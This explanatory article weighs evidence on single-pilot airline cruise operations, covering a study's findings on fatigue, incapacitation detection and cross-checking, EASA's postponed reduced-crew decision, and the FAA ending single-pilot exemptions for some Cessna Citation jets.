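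The pilot at the controls may not be fully alert either. In one experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In a 1971 study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was subtly incapacitated. If a cabin attendant looked in every 15 minutes instead, a collapse at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. A cargo flight may have no attendant, and Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that could match a copilot. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for the whole period, although healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours.

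During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot had no colleague to cross-check the diversion and chose an unsuitable airport. The crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. Pilots who expected the emergency to get worse and called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited, which is broadly consistent with the fire commanders' rule.

More automation can also create surprises. The researchers assumed that the aircraft would follow collision-avoidance orders automatically. If both aircraft did so, this would prevent a repeat of the Überlingen collision, but an unexpected manoeuvre could interrupt a lone pilot in the middle of another task, with nobody there to help sort out the confusion.

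Some results were more favourable. Pilots rated their workload during the uneventful part of the cruise as comfortable or lower. Crews also handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. When the fire began, the second pilot had been awake for less than three minutes but was already in the cockpit. The experiment had few participants, so it could easily have missed an effect of sleep inertia.

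Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that the arrangement is as safe as having two pilots at the controls, which is different from showing that it is less safe. The manufacturers had not given them details of the new systems, so they could not judge how well these would replace the second pilot. Their conclusion applies to today's cockpits, and future cockpits might do better. But the manufacturers want to remove a safeguard that works, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence.

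The savings are doubtful as well. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and found no sign that this was planned. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training.

Pilots' organisations go further than the study. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, accepts automation as an addition to two pilots but doubts that the new risks could ever become tolerable. ECA, which represents European pilots, wants independent experts, including airline pilots, to examine the risks openly. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots warn against compromising safety for "commercial convenience". Pilots also have jobs to protect, and their unions were too pessimistic about two-person crews. The study supports their specific objections about fatigue, incapacitation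 and cross-checking, but not the claim that no future technology could answer them.

EASA now plans to focus on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights, and will consider smaller crews only if that technology proves beneficial there. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) adds 12 rulemaking tasks, none of them about reducing crews.

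It is sensible to test the technology first in cockpits with two pilots. An airline could install a drowsiness detector and count how often it flags a tired pilot before the other pilot notices. This test would not show how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, so simulator studies with many more crews would still be necessary.

Regulators would also have to make sure that airlines maintained whatever replaced the second pilot. In September 2026, the FAA said it would stop letting one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*. These jets had about twice the accident rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. Because both groups had a single pilot, the comparison doesn't show what a second would have prevented. But the exemptions depended on special training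 and checks, and the FAA found incomplete and even falsified records. An inspector can easily see whether a second pilot is in the cockpit, but finding these lapses took a review that began in 2024.
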